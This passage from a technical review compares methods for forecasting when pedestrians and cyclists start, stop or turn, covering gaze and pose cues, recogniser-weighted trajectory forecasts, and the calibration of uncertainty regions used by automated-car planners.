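The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the cyclist's actual position one second later, so higher is better. The network and the tuned hand-built model have the same mean error overall, but the hand-built model is more accurate when the cyclist rides straight (23 centimetres against 31) and the network is more accurate when he turns (34 against 39). The hand-built model's constant-velocity equation describes straight riding almost perfectly, but its single turning equation has to cover both tight and wide turns.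 The model therefore spreads its forecast over a larger area, which lowers its likelihood. The difference of 0.93 in log-likelihood means that the network typically assigned about 2.5 times as much density to the true position.

The network's forecasts of left turns also began to improve about ten images, or over half a second, before an observer could first see the cyclist turning. The tuned hand-built model's forecasts recovered only around when the turn became visible. The cues therefore contained advance information about the turn that the hand-built model didn't fully use.

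Any one of the three cues cut the network's position error from 49 centimetres to 34 or 35, and adding the other two cut it by at most another 2 centimetres. Even a network without information about the raised arm did nearly as well as one with it. With only 35 tracks for training, extra inputs also make it easier for a network to memorise the tracks. Pool and colleagues erased the network's memory at random during training so that it couldn't recognise a track from its first few measurements. Without this step, the log-likelihood fell from 0.81 to −0.61.

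On the anomalous tracks the ranking reverses. The average log-likelihood of the network with all cues drops to −11.48, while the hand-built model loses only about one point. Pool and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the network uses the cues, since they say only the validity of the cues differs between the two groups. But the network without cues also does much worse on the anomalous tracks, so the riders there must have moved differently, perhaps because people turn more sharply when a car is close. The seven riders who turned in front of the car without a signal matter most for automated driving, and the network that did best on ordinary riders did worst on the group that includes them. A few terrible forecasts can produce a low average, and 16 tracks is a small sample, but the difference is too large to ignore.

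Hand-built models can also be tuned from guessed starting values, which is a practical advantage. In one version, Pool and colleagues started with a speed of 18 km/h, a left turn of 45 degrees, and a 1% chance per image that any cue changes. After tuning, this version had an average error of 31 centimetres, slightly better than the version that relied on hand-labelled images.

### Starts and stops in ordinary street video

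Recordings of real traffic are needed to show how much the surroundings reveal. In *Pedestrian Stop and Go Forecasting with Hybrid Feature Fusion*, Guo, Mordan and Alahi (2022) collected 1,008 starts and 1,138 stops from three sets of videos filmed from cars: JAAD (short clips centred on people crossing), PIE, and TITAN (filmed in central Tokyo). Their program observes a pedestrian for about a second and predicts whether the person will change between standing and walking within the next two seconds. They counted a change only if the states before and after it each lasted more than half a second, so the data leave out people who take half a step and then stop.

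The inputs are the video, the pedestrian's position and size in the image, their behaviour (walking, looking, nodding or gesturing) and a description of the place, such as the number of lanes and whether there is a zebra crossing. The score is average precision, the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Guo and colleagues balanced the test set, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset | Starts | Stops |
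|---|---|---|
| JAAD | 85.9% | 67.8% |
| PIE | 70.2% | 65.4% |
| TITAN (no labels for behaviour or place) | 65.1% | 63.6% |

Much of the high figure for starts on JAAD comes from how its makers chose the clips. A model given only a description of the place scored 74.2% there, compared with 61.5% for a model given only the pedestrian's movement. On PIE, which covers all potential crossings, the place alone gave 55.1%. A pedestrian standing at a zebra crossing is more likely to cross in a clip chosen because it shows someone crossing than on an ordinary drive.

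Stops were hard to foresee everywhere. Adding behaviour and surroundings to the movement data raised the score for starts on JAAD by 23.2 points, but the score for stops by only 3.1. People stop for reasons that these labels don't cover, and Guo and colleagues name the colour of the traffic light and the speed of the car as missing inputs. They also used hand-labelled positions and behaviour, which a car would have to estimate, with some error.

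The balanced test also overstates the precision the program would have in traffic. If 80% of the program's reports are right when half the people in the test are about to set off, only about 2% of the same program's reports would be right in the earlier example, where five of 1,000 people at kerbs step out.

Most research tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car. This is broader than predicting a sudden start, stop or turn, because it includes people who are already walking towards the road. A very simple rule seems to work well for this on the Daimler recordings of Kooij and colleagues. In *A heuristic model for pedestrian intention estimation*, Camara, Merat and Fox (2019) compared how far the pedestrian and the car each were from the point where their paths meet, and predicted that whichever was closer would go first. By the time the pedestrian reached the kerb,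 the rule was right in 53 of 55 cases, without using gaze or posture.

That result depends on multiplying the car's score by 2.15. Camara and colleagues had no separate data for choosing this factor, so they probably fitted it to the cases they tested. Without it, the rule got 42 to 44 cases right, while always predicting that the pedestrian would cross would have got 41 right. With such a small and lopsided set, a score of 96% is weak evidence about either the rule or the cues it leaves out.

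More recently, Cangut and Alver (2026) used a larger dataset in *Machine Learning-Based Pedestrian Intention Prediction Models for Collision Warning at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, combining JAAD, PIE and a third dataset, PSI, for a total of 4,835 pedestrians. They predicted crossing 0.5 to 1 second ahead from half a second of motion. A network that used only the person's own movement had a precision of 79.8% and a recall of 88.8%. One that also used the movement of other pedestrians within five metres had higher precision (85.0%) but lower recall (84.1%). They conclude that information about neighbours helps to reduce false alarms from people who move about while waiting at the kerb. However, the F1 scores are almost equal, at 84.1% and 84.6%, so a higher decision threshold on the first network might have had much the same effect.

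### Where the eyes point

Head direction often stands in for gaze because a car's camera can rarely see a pedestrian's eyes. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026) tested how much this substitution reduces prediction accuracy. Fifty-one people wore virtual-reality headsets with eye trackers and walked through a simulated shopping street while automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. A network trained and tested on the 537 usable trials observed two seconds of movement and forecast the next two.

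| Input to the network | Error two seconds ahead |
|---|---|
| Movement and distance to the shuttles | 23.9 cm |
| Plus head direction | 23.2 cm |
| Plus eye direction | 23.0 cm |
| Plus situation (angle of approach, whether the shuttle yields, and so on) | 22.7 cm |
| Plus eye direction and situation | 21.9 cm |

Eye direction reduced the error by 4% and head direction by 3%, so head direction alone provides most of this small gain. Eye direction improved the one-second forecast by about a millimetre and didn't improve the half-second forecast. It helped most, reducing the error by 5.4%, when the shuttle came diagonally from behind and people had to turn their eyes and head to see it. Simple labels for what a person was looking at, such as "a shuttle", didn't help. Eye direction and situation together reduced the error by 8.5%, nearly the sum of their separate reductions. One of the situation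 inputs, whether the car is going to yield, is already available to the car.

These averages include long stretches of steady walking, where no cue could help much, so they don't show how gaze affects the forecast of a sudden stop. Among the examples that Li and colleagues picture, the forecasts that gaze and context made worse mostly involve sudden changes of path. Li and colleagues also smoothed the tracks before training. If the smoothing was symmetrical, as it usually is, the last observed positions were partly based on positions from the next few tenths of a second. That would make the baseline look better than a car could achieve and leave less room for gaze to improve the forecast. A headset's narrow field of view also makes people move their eyes less, so gaze may help more on a real street.

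### People who look and step out anyway

These cues can mislead because people who look at a car may still walk in front of it, often because they have judged that there is time to cross. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes how pedestrians slow down or pause, judge the distance and speed of the traffic, and then cross, more often the longer the car will take to arrive. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a virtual-reality experiment in which 48 participants let about five gaps go by on average before they accepted one of 4.5 seconds. With a gap of that length, a car travelling at 50 km/h is more than 60 metres away, and a pedestrian needs only 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide.

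A glance towards the road can therefore precede either crossing or stopping. In Vinkestijn and You's figures for the PIE videos, looking towards the road went with crossing, while in Kooij and colleagues' model, having seen the car makes a walker more likely to stop. Both can hold if people look while deciding whether to cross, and then cross or stop depending on the gap. The simulated pedestrians in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) behaved consistently with this, learning to watch the car when they could not cross quickly and to look elsewhere when they could. Kooij and colleagues' model handles the simplest case correctly, because it raises the chance of a stop only if the walker has seen the car and the car would pass dangerously close.

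Someone who looks, misjudges the gap and goes is harder to predict. A glance at one car also doesn't mean that the person has seen the next, so *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of displays that show pedestrians what an automated car will do, measures gaze at the cars in two lanes separately. Too many things to look at can draw attention away from where it is needed. *Wait or cross?* also cites video observations of 319 jaywalkers in Nanjing, who were more likely to rush across when a vehicle slowed, stopped or swerved. Slowing down for a pedestrian who might step out may therefore make them more likely to do so.

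If a pedestrian looks and walks on anyway, the model still estimates his current motion correctly, because each new position fits walking. But its forecast is wrong while he is in the stopping zone, because the table keeps giving him a raised chance of stopping. How much this matters depends on how the planner uses the forecast. In the worked example, the glance, the car and the kerb together still left a 57% probability that the man walks on, so a car using the 2% threshold from the earlier braking calculation would brake for him anyway.

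If a car wrongly takes a cue to mean that a pedestrian is more likely to step into the road, it slows a little unnecessarily, but if it wrongly takes a cue to mean that a step is less likely, it may hit them. With the same threshold, a car could ignore pedestrians at the kerb because they had seen it only if fewer than one in 50 of them then stepped out. The Daimler recordings can't provide that figure because their participants were acting in supervised sessions.

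## Does recognising a transition improve the trajectory forecast?

A car's planner works from predicted positions, so recognising that someone has started to walk helps only if it makes the forecast of those positions more accurate. In the experiment that measured this most directly, recognition hardly improved the forecast, although a learned forecast was far better than a simple one.

### From one second of track to 2.5 seconds of path

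A trajectory forecast predicts the position of one body point, usually the head or the centre of gravity, at a series of future times. The planner has to add the rest of the body around that point. On a bicycle, the front wheel reaches more than half a metre ahead of the rider's head.

Goldhammer and colleagues use nearly the same network for forecasting as for recognition. The input is again the last second of the track, expressed as polynomial coefficients, but the output coefficients describe the future path. The next 2.5 seconds are divided into five half-second windows. In each window, one polynomial of degree 2 gives the forward position and another the sideways position, so 30 numbers describe the whole path. The program can use them to calculate the position at any moment, and it places the curve on the map using the person's present position and direction. The network is trained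 to minimise the squared error between its output and the path the person actually took.

The baseline is a Kalman filter that assumes constant velocity. The woman in the earlier example accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² until she walks at 1.4 m/s. After 0.3 seconds she is moving at 0.6 m/s, so the filter predicts that she will cover 60 centimetres in the next second. She will actually cover 1.24 metres, because she is still speeding up. A network trained on many starts can learn that people who have just begun to move usually reach walking pace.

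### What 34 cm/s means

Goldhammer and colleagues call their time-normalised position error the average specific average Euclidean error (ASAEE):

ASAEE = (1/N) × Σ AEE(t) / t

AEE(t) is the average position error t seconds ahead. The sum runs over N = 125 moments, from 0.02 to 2.5 seconds, and dividing by t gives a result in centimetres per second.

On scenes with pedestrian starts, the network's error score was about 34 cm/s. If the error grows evenly with time, that is 34 centimetres at one second ahead and 85 centimetres at 2.5 seconds. If the forecast misses an acceleration, the error grows with the square of time, and the same score corresponds to 27 centimetres at one second and 1.7 metres at 2.5 seconds. Either way, the error at one second is around 30 centimetres, which a pedestrian covers in about a fifth of a second.

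Dividing by t also gives the first few tenths of a second a lot of weight. A constant error of 2 centimetres gives a score of 4.3 cm/s, so the scores of 4 to 8 cm/s for people standing still probably reflect mostly swaying and measurement noise.

### One network or several

The single network learns from all movements at once. The two-stage forecast uses one specialised network for each movement primitive and joins their results in a weighted sum:

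ŷ(t) = Σ p_m × ŷ_m(t)

Here ŷ_m(t) is the position that the specialised model for movement m forecasts t seconds ahead, and p_m is the recogniser's score for that movement. Goldhammer and colleagues apply the weights to the polynomial coefficients, which gives the same forecast because the position is a weighted sum of the coefficients.

The table compares the designs by ASAEE, in cm/s, on the smaller set of pedestrian scenes with hand-marked heel movements. For starts and stops, it includes only forecasts made during the transition.

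| Forecast | Starts | Stops | Steady walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity filter | 49.9 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| Single network | 31.7 | 21.4 | 22.4 |
| Two-stage, recogniser uses the track | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| Two-stage, recogniser uses video silhouettes | 31.9 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| Two-stage, formulas for starting and stopping | 35.2 | 21.8 | 42.0 |
| Two-stage, perfect labels | 30.2 | 19.0 | 21.4 |

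The single network's error was 36.5% lower than the filter's on starts and 40.7% lower on stops. For cyclists, it was 46% lower on starts and 34% lower on stops, but 11% higher on steady riding, because the filter assumes constant speed, which is nearly true there.

Adding a recogniser did not improve the forecast further. The error on starts changed by no more than half a centimetre per second, and the error on stops rose by 4 to 7%. Even perfect labels would have lowered the single network's error by only 4.9% on starts, or about 1.5 centimetres one second ahead, and by 11% on stops.

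On the full set of 321 test scenes, which include standing and walking before and after each transition, the two-stage forecast reduced the error from 6.9 to 4.7 cm/s for standing people and from 25.5 to 23.4 cm/s for walkers. The error rose in the scenes where a car most needs the forecast, from 33.6 to 34.4 cm/s in scenes with starts and from 22.7 to 25.2 cm/s in scenes with stops.

### Why the recogniser added nothing

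A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average of all the futures that followed similar tracks. Let x be the track, y the future position and m the movement. Probability theory gives

E[y | x] = Σ P(m | x) × E[y | x, m]

The left side is the single network's ideal output, and the right side is the ideal two-stage forecast, in which a perfectly calibrated recogniser supplies the weights and a perfect specialised model forecasts each movement. The two sides are equal, so a recogniser that uses only the track can't improve on a single network that has already learned everything the track contains.

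Suppose 100 pedestrians at a kerb have the same track so far, and one second later 60 of them will be one metre into the road while 40 will not have moved. The single network forecasts 0.6 metres. The two-stage forecast is also 0.6 metres (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0), so both miss by 48 centimetres on average. If the recogniser gives starting a weight of only 0.3, the two-stage forecast misses by 54 centimetres on average. But if a second sensor identifies who is setting off with 95% accuracy, and the recogniser adjusts its weights accordingly, the average miss drops to about 9 centimetres.

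In practice a network has limited training data, so splitting the task could still make learning easier, but it also leaves less data for each model. In the full pedestrian set, only 130 of the 747 training scenes were stopping scenes.

The recogniser that used video silhouettes had extra information and detected starts 70 milliseconds earlier than the track-based one, but this affects only a few of the forecasts made during a start. There was also little to gain, because even a perfect label identifies only that a person is starting, not her direction or walking speed. Goldhammer and colleagues note that starts are the hardest scenes to forecast because a track has no clear direction at the beginning. For stops, no system on the street could achieve the full 11%, because the labels depend partly on later movement.

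The row with formulas uses equations for how people typically speed up or slow down, with parameters fitted to the recordings. On stops, the formulas were almost as good as the single network, but when the recogniser misclassified a steady walker as stopping, they predicted that the walker would halt. This nearly doubled the error for steady walkers. The specialised networks were much less sensitive to such mistakes, presumably because they still follow the track when it shows a steady speed.

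### When the recogniser has its own source of information

The result was different when the recogniser used a sensor that the forecaster didn't. *Cooperative Starting Intention Detection of Cyclists Based on Smart Devices and Infrastructure* (Bieshaar, Zernetsch and colleagues, 2017) combined motion sensors in a phone the cyclist carried with cameras at the intersection. The combined recogniser weighted the specialised forecasting models. According to Zernetsch and colleagues, the error on starts fell by 21%, and the system forecast as accurately as one with perfect labels.

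Recognising starts could improve the forecast much more for cyclists than for pedestrians, for whom perfect labels had reduced the error by only 4.9%. One likely reason is that a cyclist who sets off soon travels much faster than a pedestrian, so recognising the start late adds more error. The study also shows that once a system matches perfect labels, only better specialised models can reduce the error further.

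Giving the recogniser a second source of data isn't enough to improve the forecast if recognition is slow. In their 2021 study of cyclists, Zernetsch and colleagues gave the recogniser silhouettes from two cameras as well as the track, while the forecasting models had only the track. The two-stage forecast and the single network both had an overall error of 21 cm/s. The two-stage forecast had lower errors on right turns (41 cm/s against 57), left turns (49 against 55) and stops (30 against 32), but a much higher error on starts (61 against 46). Zernetsch and colleagues attribute the higher error on starts to late recognition, because with perfect weights the two-stage forecast was better on starts too.

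The way they measured position may have added to the problem. They combined probability distributions instead of single positions, and scored the most likely position. The forecast for a waiting cyclist is concentrated on an area roughly 40 times smaller on average than the forecast for a starting one, so its peak is much higher. As a result, the most likely position stays where the cyclist is waiting until the recogniser puts the probability of a start above 95%.

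The Aschaffenburg group later tested every pairing of a track-based or video-based recogniser with a track-based or video-based forecaster. The forecast improved clearly only when the recogniser added information that the forecaster lacked. The best two-stage system was no more accurate than the best single network that used video.

### Giving the video to the forecaster

This suggests a simpler design: giving the extra information directly to the forecasting network. Zernetsch, Trupp and colleagues tried this in *Cyclist Trajectory Forecasts by Incorporation of Multi-View Video Information* (2021), using two cameras at a right angle to each other at the Aschaffenburg intersection. From the last second of video they took ten images per camera, five from the latest 0.08 seconds and five spread over the rest of that second. A separate network calculated the optical flow between successive images.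 A 3D convolutional network then extracted features from the images, the flow or both, and the final layers combined these features with the cyclist's track to forecast the next 2.5 seconds. The baseline was a recurrent network that used only the track.

| Input besides the track | Error (ASAEE) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.1 cm/s |
| Images, one camera | 20.9 or 21.2 cm/s |
| Images, both cameras | 19.6 cm/s |
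| Optical flow, one camera | 19.8 or 19.7 cm/s |
| Optical flow, both cameras | 18.9 cm/s |
| Images and flow, both cameras | 19.4 cm/s |

Flow from both cameras reduced the error by 10%, or by 13% when each cyclist counts equally regardless of recording length. The group has since reported a gain of 16.9% from flow, perhaps for a later version of the network. Images without flow brought no statistically significant improvement for most movements, and adding them to flow made the forecast slightly worse. Zernetsch and colleagues think flow works better because it already contains the speed and direction of each movement, whereas images include a lot of background irrelevant to the cyclist's path.

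Half of the samples show waiting cyclists, for whom the track is enough, so the overall average understates the gain for the others. The error fell by 22% on left turns, from 46 to 36 cm/s, by 13% on starts and by only 5% on stops. At the beginning of a turn, the track-only network often forecast that the cyclist would ride straight on. It also mistook the side-to-side wobble of a cyclist going straight for the beginning of a turn. The video showed riders turning their heads before their path began to bend, and some stopped pedalling.

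The comparison probably favoured the track-only baseline. Zernetsch and colleagues tried many configurations of that network, which trained in two hours, but could not do so for the video network, which took two weeks. The video network needed 13 milliseconds per forecast with optical flow, which is fast enough for use in traffic, but it relies on two fixed viewpoints that a car does not have.

### Giving the pose to the forecaster

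A car can estimate a person's pose from its own camera. Quintero and colleagues compared eleven joints with recorded movements, then forecast with only the best-matching movement model instead of a weighted sum of models. Bieshaar and colleagues report this method's mean errors one second ahead as 24.4 centimetres for walking, 26.7 for stopping and 37.4 for starting. Starting was the hardest of the three to forecast, even in nearly noise-free laboratory recordings.

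*Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (Kress, Jeske and colleagues, 2021) uses 2,351 pedestrian and 1,075 cyclist tracks, recorded on real streets from a car driving through Aschaffenburg. The people were up to 25 metres away, and training and testing used different places. The input was one second of either the head track or the 3D positions of 13 joints. One kind of forecaster outputs a single bell-shaped region for each future moment, and the other gives each cell of a grid a probability. The score resembles ASAEE, but it averages the distance from the true position over the whole forecast region, so a wide spread also counts as error.

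For pedestrians, poses lowered this error by 9.7% with the bell-shaped forecast and 7.2% with the grid. The gain was largest on starts, at 14% and 12%, and only about 2% for people who were waiting. In one example, a man stands at the kerb, and his track is a single unmoving point that doesn't show which way he is facing. The track-only network therefore spreads the small probability of a start in several directions. The network with poses puts most of that probability on the road because it can use the direction his body faces, which even a perfect "starting" label would not provide.

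Adding poses improved the forecasts for cyclists overall, by 6.0% with the bell-shaped forecast and 4.9% with the grid. But poses made the bell-shaped forecast 17% worse on starts and 6 to 7% worse on turns. With poses, the network spread its forecasts for starting cyclists over almost twice the area, which worsens this score even if the wider region is more realistic. With the grid, poses improved the forecasts for starts and turns by 5 to 8%.

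In the group's other comparisons, which tested forecasts of single positions, using poses improved the forecasts by up to 6.9% for pedestrians and up to 17.9% for cyclists. These are the best results among observation periods from 0.2 to 1.0 seconds, so the typical gain is smaller.

Kress and colleagues also gave the network a map of pavements, roads and obstacles. The map barely changed the position error, because past movement mostly determines where a person can be over such a short time. But it did reduce the share of a pedestrian's forecast that fell on fixed obstacles, such as walls and parked cars, from 1.58% to 0.68% at 2.5 seconds.

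### Forecasting models from 2025 and 2026

Most driving research with poses predicts a pedestrian's direction or whether they will cross, as *Legs Over Arms* points out, so few recent studies use poses to forecast whole paths. One that does is *SGNetPose+* (Ghiya, AlShami and Kalita, 2025), which adds a skeleton of 13 joints to SGNet, a network that estimates a rough goal for each future step and uses these goals to work out the path. It forecasts the box around a pedestrian in a car's camera image up to 1.5 seconds ahead.

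On the JAAD clips, adding the skeleton lowered the squared error by 7 to 10%, which is a reduction of only 3 to 5% in typical distance. For the last forecast position, 1.5 seconds ahead, the typical error fell from 35 to 33 pixels. On PIE, which covers ordinary driving, the reduction in squared error shrank from 7.3% over half a second to 1.3% over 1.5 seconds, and the skeleton did not make the last position more accurate. On JAAD, giving the network joint angles instead of joint positions raised the squared error about 5% above that of using no pose.

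These results cover only pedestrians whose pose the program could estimate. On JAAD, that left less than a third of the test data. The excluded pedestrians are probably often small, blurred or half hidden in the image, and a car has to forecast their paths too.

A network that does not use poses achieved gains of a similar size. *TrajMamba* (Peng, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) first assumes that the pedestrian will continue in a straight line at their average speed over the last five images, and the network predicts only the deviation from that forecast. The deviation is close to zero for someone walking steadily, so the network mainly has to model departures from steady motion. It also receives the car's speed, because the car's movement shifts everything in the camera image. One second ahead, its final error on PIE was 17.0 pixels, compared with 17.8 for SGNet. On JAAD the two were practically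 equal, at 30.8 and 30.9.

Errors in pixels are hard to translate into distances on the road. If one metre spans 100 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, then an error of 17 pixels is 17 centimetres there but half a metre at 30 metres. The car's speed may also help the forecast because human drivers made these recordings, and a driver who brakes has often seen that somebody is about to step out. A network can learn to use that braking as a cue, but the cue would be missing in an automated car with no human driver.

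The weighted sum survives in newer designs, although the division into starting, stopping and walking usually doesn't. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*, have one network produce two paths. The first is a plan that allows for what other people are likely to do, and the second is a full forecast from all the inputs. The final path is

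final = plan + α × (full − plan)

This is the same as weighting the plan by 1 − α and the full forecast by α. The network learns α for each future moment together with everything else, so training needs no hand-labelled movements and the forecast doesn't depend on a separate recogniser that might detect a start too late.

On a common benchmark of walking pedestrians, this addition left the errors on two scenes unchanged and cut the final error on a third from 0.41 to 0.34 metres, using the best of 20 forecasts. Chen and colleagues split the path by how people respond to one another and average the errors over all walkers, so their results can't show whether a learned weight handles a sudden start better than a recogniser does. Testing that would require separate errors for starts and stops, which Goldhammer and colleagues reported for their pedestrians.

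## Can the forecast's stated uncertainty be trusted?

Most of the forecasts compared so far give one position for each future moment. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 pedestrians step a metre into the road and 40 stay at the kerb, the best single position is 0.6 metres into the road, where none of them will be. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud fitted to the same pedestrians is centred on that position. Its inner 30% region, from 0.4 to 0.8 metres into the road, should contain about 30 of them but contains none, and its 95% region contains all 100. A car that plans with this cloud therefore uses the wrong probabilities at both levels.

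### Counting hits

A forecast is reliable if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose a program makes 100 forecasts of where a person will be in one second, each with a region that should contain the person with 95% probability. The program is reliable at that level if 95 of the regions do contain the person. If only 80 do, it is overconfident, and a car that keeps just clear of the regions will misjudge one person in five. If all 100 do, it is probably underconfident, and the car will slow down for people it could have passed safely.

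Chance also affects the number of hits. A perfectly reliable program, with a true hit rate of 95%, would score between 91 and 99 hits in about 97% of 100-forecast tests, so a test of that size can't distinguish it from a program with a true rate of 92%.

Reliability alone is easy to achieve. A program could ignore a cyclist's track and always draw the region where 95% of past cyclists ended up. It would pass the reliability test, but the region would be too large to plan around. Sharpness measures how small the regions are, and it is only worth comparing between forecasts that are about equally reliable.

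Zernetsch and colleagues check every confidence level from 1% to 99% with a method that works for forecast distributions of any shape. They draw random points from the forecast and count how many lie where the forecast density is at least as high as at the cyclist's true position. If 700 of 1,000 do, the true position lies on the edge of the 70% region. Repeating this for all forecasts shows how often the true position falls inside the region for each level. The reliability error is the average gap between these observed rates and the stated ones, over all levels and all forecast times up to 2.5 seconds, so 0 is perfect. To measure sharpness, they divide the area of a region by how far ahead the forecast looks and average the results.

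### Why one cloud fails for people who wait

The group's 2019 study, *Trajectory Forecasts with Uncertainties of Vulnerable Road Users*, trained a network to output one Gaussian for each future moment. According to Kress and colleagues, its forecasts for cyclists were reliable for starts, stops and turns but underconfident for steady riding and waiting. When Zernetsch and colleagues used the same design as their baseline in 2021, its average reliability error was 0.20 overall and 0.29 for waiting cyclists. For waiting cyclists, the largest gap between stated and observed probability was 66 percentage points. If the stated probability at that point were 30%, for example, the predicted region would have contained the cyclist about 96% of the time.

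A small calculation shows how such a gap arises. Suppose that at the forecast time, 95% of waiting cyclists will be within a few centimetres of where they were waiting and 5% will be two metres further on. Along the direction of travel, the Gaussian with the same mean and spread is centred 10 centimetres ahead of the waiting position and has a standard deviation of 44 centimetres. Its 30% region contains 94% of the cyclists. Its 95% region contains 95% of them, as stated, but none of those who set off.

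### A cloud for each movement

Zernetsch and colleagues replaced the single Gaussian with a two-stage forecast that adds up clouds instead of positions:

D(y) = Σ p_s × F_s(y)

Here F_s is the cloud for movement s, and p_s is the weight the recogniser gives it. The specialised models for starting, stopping, moving and turning left or right each output a Gaussian. A single Gaussian fitted waiting badly, so the team used the same mixture of Gaussians for every track.

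The table gives the reliability error and the size of the 95% region, in square metres per second of forecast time.

| Movement | Error, one Gaussian | Error, mixture | Region, one Gaussian | Region, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Waiting | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Starting | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Stopping | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.55 | 2.03 |
| Turning left | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4.99 | 3.03 |
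| Turning right | 0.05 | 0.03 | 4.87 | 2.98 |
| Moving | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.99 | 3.39 |

The mixture cut the overall reliability error by 85% and shrank the 95% regions for every movement except waiting. For waiting cyclists, the size of the 68% region fell from 0.19 to 0.02 while the 95% region nearly doubled. This makes sense because a waiting cyclist will almost certainly stay put but might ride off. Zernetsch and colleagues attribute the large 95% regions to the few forecasts made less than 2.5 seconds before a start, in which the cyclist's true path includes setting off.

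The recogniser added little to point forecasts, which can't show two likely outcomes, but it helps represent uncertainty. It lets a network that would otherwise output one Gaussian output a weighted sum of Gaussians, which can have two peaks. A network that could output a distribution of any shape would gain nothing from a recogniser that uses the same track. The usual position error was equal for both designs, so it doesn't capture the improvement.

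The peaks don't have to correspond to named movements. A network can also learn several Gaussians and their weights by itself, and Zernetsch and colleagues compared their mixture only with a single Gaussian. But named movements let engineers check the weights separately. The team tested whether, for example, movements given a 50% probability happened half the time, and corrected the scores where this helped. The correction improved the probabilities for waiting versus moving and for turning versus going straight. It made those for left versus right slightly worse, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, which left few examples in between to learn from.

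Better recognition also makes the regions sharper. When the Aschaffenburg group replaced a track-only recogniser with one that used video, the 95% regions became 14% smaller on average. When the recogniser gives the correct movement a higher probability, the forecast shifts probability from the wrong peak to the right one, so the region no longer has to cover both.

These results come from about 330 test scenes, a fifth of the recordings. Forecasts made a few hundredths of a second apart in the same scene are nearly identical, so the number of independent checks is much closer to 330 than to the number of forecasts. That is enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points, but not to verify a 99% region, because the actual position should fall outside it in only about three of 330 independent cases.

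### An outline drawn direction by direction

*Quantile Surfaces* (Bieshaar, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) learns the shape of the uncertainty region from data instead of choosing it in advance. The method starts from a point forecast and records, for each training example, the direction and distance from that point to the cyclist's actual position. A small network then learns, for each direction, the distance that a given share of cyclists stay within. Joining the points at these distances gives the region's outline.

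For the 90% outline, the training penalty is 0.9 per metre if the cyclist ends up beyond the predicted distance and 0.1 per metre if the cyclist ends up short of it. Moving the outline outwards slightly raises the penalty for each cyclist inside it and lowers the penalty by nine times as much for each cyclist outside. The total is therefore lowest when there are nine cyclists inside for every one outside.

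The team trained the network on 819 cyclist tracks from Aschaffenburg and tested it on 237. Its forecast regions were well calibrated at all confidence levels and forecast times, while a network with a Gaussian output was generally underconfident, and its calibration worsened at longer forecast times. Even the 95% and 99% regions stayed fairly small up to 1.5 seconds, then grew steeply. Their size also varied more from case to case at longer times, so the network was not simply giving every cyclist the same large region.

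The method can add regions to any existing point forecast and doesn't need a specialised model for each movement, which saves a lot of labelling. In this test, however, the network received the recogniser's current estimate of the movement as an input. The method's main weakness is that the region must be in one piece, with a straight line from the centre to every point staying inside it. If a person may either stay at the kerb or end up in the road, the region must also include the ground in between.

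### A grid of probabilities

The grid forecasts of Kress and colleagues can have separate peaks without a recogniser. The cells measure 35 by 35 centimetres, and the network outputs one grid for each of five moments up to 2.52 seconds ahead. In one example, a cyclist waits at an intersection for oncoming traffic to pass before turning left. When the network takes poses as input, the grid has one peak where he stands and another along the turn.

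At first the grids were overconfident. During training, the cell where the person really ended up had the target value 1 and all others 0, so the network was penalised as heavily for missing by one cell as for missing by ten. Kress and colleagues therefore spread the target over the neighbouring cells as a small bell curve. On validation data for pedestrians, this lowered the reliability error from 8.6% to 4.6%. (They calculate it slightly differently from Zernetsch and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

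On the test data, neither type of forecast was better throughout. The table shows the reliability error for pedestrians.

| Forecast | All | Waiting | Starting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, head track | 4.9% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian, poses | 3.4% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Grid, head track | 7.1% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 10.3% |
| Grid, poses | 4.5% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| Grid, poses and map | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 6.4% |

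The Gaussian forecast was least reliable for people who were waiting, as it had been with the fixed cameras. The grid forecast was much more reliable for them, but less reliable than the Gaussian for people who were stopping. When both used poses, the grid's 95% regions were about 30% larger overall.

For turning cyclists, the grid with poses was seriously overconfident. Its error was 19% on left turns and 21% on right turns, compared with 7% and 10% for the Gaussian with poses. The grid's regions were less than half as large, so it would look better if only sharpness were compared. Kress and colleagues tuned the spread of the training target on pedestrians and reused it for cyclists to save computing time, and they expect separate tuning to help. The map improved the grid's reliability for pedestrians but raised its error for cyclists from 7.6% to 9.0%.

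### Overtaking a cyclist in simulation

In *Probabilistic VRU Trajectory Forecasting for Model-Predictive Planning* (2021), Schneegans, Eilbrecht and colleagues connected two of these methods to a planner. A simulated car had to overtake cyclists whose tracks came from the Aschaffenburg recordings while staying at least 1.5 metres from the forecast regions. The planner calculated a path for the next few seconds, the car drove the first 240 milliseconds of it, and the planner then calculated a new path from new forecasts.

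Each edge of a region adds to the planner's computing time, so the team drew a rectangle around each 90% region. The rectangle covers more ground than the region, which makes it safer but somewhat less sharp. If a mixture has two separate peaks, the rectangle also covers the gap between them.

No run ended in a collision. The car overtook the cyclist in some runs, but in others the regions were so large that it had to slow down and stay behind. The sharpness of the forecast therefore affected how often the car could pass. Quantile surfaces produced larger regions than the mixture, especially further ahead.

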